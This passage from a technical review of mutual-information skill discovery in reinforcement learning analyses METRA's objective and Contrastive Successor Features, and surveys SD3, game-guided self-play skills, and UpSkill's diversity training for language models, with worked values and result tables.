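where z̃ is a random skill. The first term is METRA's own objective for the features. For small δ and d-dimensional skills, the logarithm in the second term is approximately ‖δ‖²/(2d). METRA's penalty on ‖δ‖² has the same form, so its feature loss approximates the contrastive bound.

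The approximation is good for steps of about the length METRA allows. With two-dimensional skills and a step of length 1, the exact logarithm is 0.24 and the approximation is 0.25. The approximation is much worse for unusually long steps: at length 3, the values are 1.59 and 2.25. METRA also learns the weight of its penalty instead of fixing it at 1/(2d). A different weight changes the scale of the best features but not their shape.

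At METRA's scale, with two-dimensional skills and an average ‖δ‖² of 1, the bound cannot exceed 0.76 nats for a single transition, which corresponds to about two perfectly distinguishable skills. The agent may have many more than two useful directions, as with VISR's skills, so the bound is a poor measure of what METRA has learned.

An experiment supports the connection more directly. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's feature loss with the contrastive bound and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the ant covered as much ground as before.

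### The missing term

The third proposition is about the policy. METRA rewards it with δ·z alone, leaving out the second term of the contrastive bound. Zheng and colleagues call the missing part an "anti-exploration" term. With this term included, the reward would be

δ·z − log E exp(δ·z̃) = log q(z|s,s′) − log p(z),

where q is the discriminator that the features imply. This is the reward that VIC and DIAYN use, with a transition in place of a state.

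The table shows the difference for two-dimensional skills.

| Change in the features over one step | METRA's reward | Reward with the term restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Length 1, in the skill's direction | 1 | 0.76 |
| Length 2, in the skill's direction | 2 | 1.18 |
| Length 4, in the skill's direction | 4 | 1.58 |
| Length 1, at right angles to the skill | 0 | −0.24 |

With the term restored, longer steps bring diminishing gains, and moving in an unrelated direction is worse than staying still. This probably discourages the policy from moving at all early in training, when it has not yet learned which way each skill should go.

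The proposition itself gives a more abstract interpretation. It states that METRA's policy objective is a lower bound on

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;δ).

This expression is an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps information about one variable while discarding other information. Here the policy should make transitions informative about the skill while reducing the information the features carry about those transitions.

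The proof is only approximate. It estimates an entropy from samples, replaces it with mutual information and assumes the first proposition holds. For continuous features, the mutual information between a transition and an exact function of that transition is generally infinite, so the replacement is not strictly valid. The change in the reward is a firmer explanation of METRA's behaviour than the information bottleneck is.

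### Contrastive Successor Features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw random skills of length 1, run the policy and add the transitions to the replay buffer.
2. Update φ to increase the contrastive bound, with a weight of 5 on its second term.
3. Train a network ψ(s,a,z) to predict the discounted sum of future δ. These are successor features, as in VISR and APS.
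4. Update the policy to choose actions with a high ψ(s,a,z)·z, which is the expected sum of the rewards δ·z.

CSF needs no separate constraint or learned penalty weight. This removes three of METRA's settings and adds one, the weight of 5.

The researchers tested CSF on METRA's five environments and a second robot-arm environment, with ten random seeds. It matched the best earlier methods' coverage in four of the six. It covered much more than METRA in the added environment but less on the quadruped. In goal-reaching tests, which measured how long the robot stayed at the goal, CSF did better than METRA on the ant and worse on the quadruped, humanoid and kitchen. Overall, the two methods are roughly equal. However, they sometimes used different kinds of skills, such as eight-dimensional skills for CSF and two-dimensional ones for METRA on the humanoid.

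Two further experiments with the ant show that CSF depends on both its policy objective and the form of its bound. When the researchers restored the missing term, so that the policy maximised the bound on mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills. In the second experiment, they kept the method but replaced δ·z in the bound with three other ways to score a transition and a skill. One used a single general network for the pair of states, and the other two used standard similarity functions. All three performed very poorly.

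The first result supports Park and colleagues on the main question, which is what the policy should maximise. CSF learns its features from mutual information but trains its policy with METRA's reward. The reply therefore supports using mutual information to learn features, but it also indicates that maximising mutual information is not enough to make the ant travel.

The second result also suggests that a bound on mutual information is not all that matters. A contrastive bound is valid for any score function, so if the bound were enough, at least one of the alternatives to δ·z might have worked. With δ·z, the changes in the features add up to a displacement over the episode, which mutual information does not measure. The contrastive loss discourages very long steps, so the agent still needs many steps to go far in feature space. CSF thus keeps a rough measure of distance without enforcing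 METRA's constraint.

Both experiments measured how many horizontal positions the ant visited, so a policy that maximised mutual information by learning distinguishable poses could still have scored badly. "Failed to discover skills" therefore means only that the ant did not learn to travel widely, which is what Park and colleagues predicted for this objective.

### What mutual-information skills are optimal for

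There is still a theoretical case for maximising mutual information. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine represent every policy by its visitation distribution, a point with one coordinate for each state. These points form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and corners.

If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s). This is linear in ρ, so every reward has an optimal corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward. An agent that had learned a policy for each corner could solve any such task by choosing the right one.

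Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill and the mean of all the skills:

I(S;Z) = E[ KL( p(s|z) ‖ p(s) ) ].

If the algorithm can use any number of skills and choose how often to run each, maximising mutual information gives positive probability only to skills at corners, and these skills all have the same divergence from the mean. Each learned skill is therefore the best policy for some task.

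But the skills do not cover all the corners. Each new skill must have the same divergence from the mean as the others, which adds a condition on where the mean can lie. In an environment with n states, the mean has only enough free coordinates to meet these conditions for n different skills, unless the corners happen to line up in a special way. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power n. With ten states and four actions, the agent learns at most ten skills, out of up to 1,048,576 corners. A larger or continuous skill space would only produce duplicates.

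The paper also proves a positive result. When an adversary chooses the reward, the average visitation distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information is the starting point with the lowest worst-case loss. The agent starts with a distribution ρ and moves to a new distribution ρ* after the adversary chooses. Its loss is the sum of its regret, which is the reward it loses by not behaving optimally, and the divergence KL(ρ* ‖ ρ), which represents the effort of adapting.

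This can differ from the starting point with the highest state entropy. Suppose one action moves the agent permanently to state 1, and another moves it permanently to one of four other states at random. To maximise state entropy, the agent takes the second action 80% of the time, so that it visits all five states equally often. To maximise mutual information, it takes each action half the time.

| | Highest state entropy | Highest mutual information |
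|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each other state | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Cost of adapting to a reward in state 1 | 1.61 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Cost of adapting to a reward in the other states | 0.22 nats | 0.69 nats |

The table applies when the reward is large enough for the agent to adapt completely. Mutual information does better in the worst case because it ignores variation that the agent cannot control. Visiting four random states evenly increases state entropy but doesn't prepare the agent for more tasks.

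The theorem idealises adaptation by assuming that the agent adjusts its visitation distribution directly, without exploring or working out how changes in its network affect the states it visits. Its penalty for adapting also ignores distance. The penalty is the same for a state next to the agent's usual path and one at the far end of a maze if their starting probabilities are the same. Because the theorem assumes a learner for which distance makes no difference, it does not resolve METRA's objection.

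The result also has little bearing on the usual fine-tuning test. The optimal starting point is the average of all the skills, but on URLB the agent picks one skill and trains it further. So it starts from a single learned skill, and the same paper shows that the learned skills cannot include every optimal policy.

### Adding exploration, or a game

Some recent methods keep an objective close to mutual information and add another reason to explore. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, present SD3, which rewards a skill for visiting states that other skills rarely visit:

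r = log [ λ p(s|z) / ( λ p(s|z) p(z) + Σ p(s|z′) p(z′) ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other skills z′. With λ = 1, the average reward is exactly the mutual information. For larger λ, it lies between I(S;Z) and I(S;Z) + log λ.

A larger weight λ reduces the penalty for overlap between skills. With two equally likely skills, a skill earns 0.69 nats in a state that only it visits, whatever the value of λ. In a state that both visit equally often, it earns 0 when λ = 1 and 0.41 nats when λ = 3. It therefore has less incentive to avoid shared states when λ is larger.

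The reward is still capped at log K and still ignores distance, so Xiao and colleagues add a second reward for states that are new to the current skill. A conditional autoencoder, which also estimates the densities p(s|z), compresses each state into a short random code. The second reward is the divergence between the code's distribution and a fixed standard distribution, which tends to be small for familiar states. Together, the two rewards first separate the skills, then let each one expand, and separate them again where they meet. Xiao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on URLB, including with image observations.

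*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives mutual information a smaller role. Its agents learn by playing sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing against earlier versions of themselves. A high-level policy chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a low-level policy carries it out. Both receive the game reward, and the low-level policy also gets a small DIAYN-style reward for making its skills recognisable.

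In this view, the game determines which behaviours are worth learning, and mutual information only assigns them different skill labels. DIAYN can plausibly be read the same way, with random actions producing varied behaviour that the discriminator divides up. This would explain why the same objective can produce useful movements in one setting and static poses in another.

Rho and colleagues compared skills by using a vision-language model to describe a video of each one, then measuring how much the descriptions differed. Their skills scored about twice as high as the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on the ant and a humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. The measure somewhat favours their method, because a video without a recognisable purpose adds no diversity, and only their agents had trained on a reward that gave their behaviour a purpose.

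Five people, including two of the researchers, also controlled the robots by choosing skills with a keyboard. They steered the ant and humanoid through mazes and used the ant to push a cube, succeeding in at least 84% of attempts on average without further training of the robots. But these agents are not reward-free, and their skills are limited to what the game requires, so a humanoid that learns to box is unlikely to learn to use its fingers.

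### Skills for language models

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies mutual information to language models that get several attempts at a problem. Training a model to be correct on one attempt can make its answers nearly identical, so further attempts add little. UpSkill puts a strategy number from 1 to 5 in the prompt and rewards the model for answering differently under each number. At test time, the model makes one attempt with each number.

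The reward uses the state-entropy form, with the text of the response in place of the state. For each token, a word or part of a word, it compares the token's probability under the chosen strategy with its average probability under all five:

r = Σ log [ p(token | z) / average of p(token | z̃) ].

No discriminator is needed, because a language model computes these probabilities itself. But the average weights all the strategies equally, even after the first tokens have made some of them unlikely. DADS makes the same approximation. A recognisable strategy can therefore receive a reward of up to log 5 for every token, although the mutual information between the strategy and the whole response cannot exceed log 5 = 1.61 nats. The reward is not strictly an estimate of mutual information, and it can favour differences between responses that extend over more tokens.

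In a small arithmetic test, training on correctness alone gave a success rate of 0.793, whether the model had one attempt or five. With UpSkill, the success rate over five attempts rose to 0.897, but the rate for a single attempt fell to 0.390. Some strategies seldom worked but solved problems the others missed.

The researchers then trained three larger models on 2,000 grade-school maths problems and tested them on 500 others. The table shows how much each model's success over five attempts changed after this training.

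| Model | Correctness only | Correctness and UpSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

UpSkill's gains for Qwen and Llama were modest and did not reduce single-attempt accuracy, but the researchers excluded runs in which training failed. The smallest model did much worse with UpSkill, possibly because it had less capacity and had already been trained extensively. On a separate programming test, models trained with UpSkill generally did no better than those trained on correctness alone.

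Shah and colleagues also prove that higher mutual information guarantees a larger improvement over several attempts. The proof assumes that whenever a strategy changes the distribution of responses, it changes the probability of a correct answer proportionally. Two strategies that give the same solution in different words would violate this assumption but could still have the maximum mutual information because, as with the robot's poses, the objective doesn't measure whether a difference matters.
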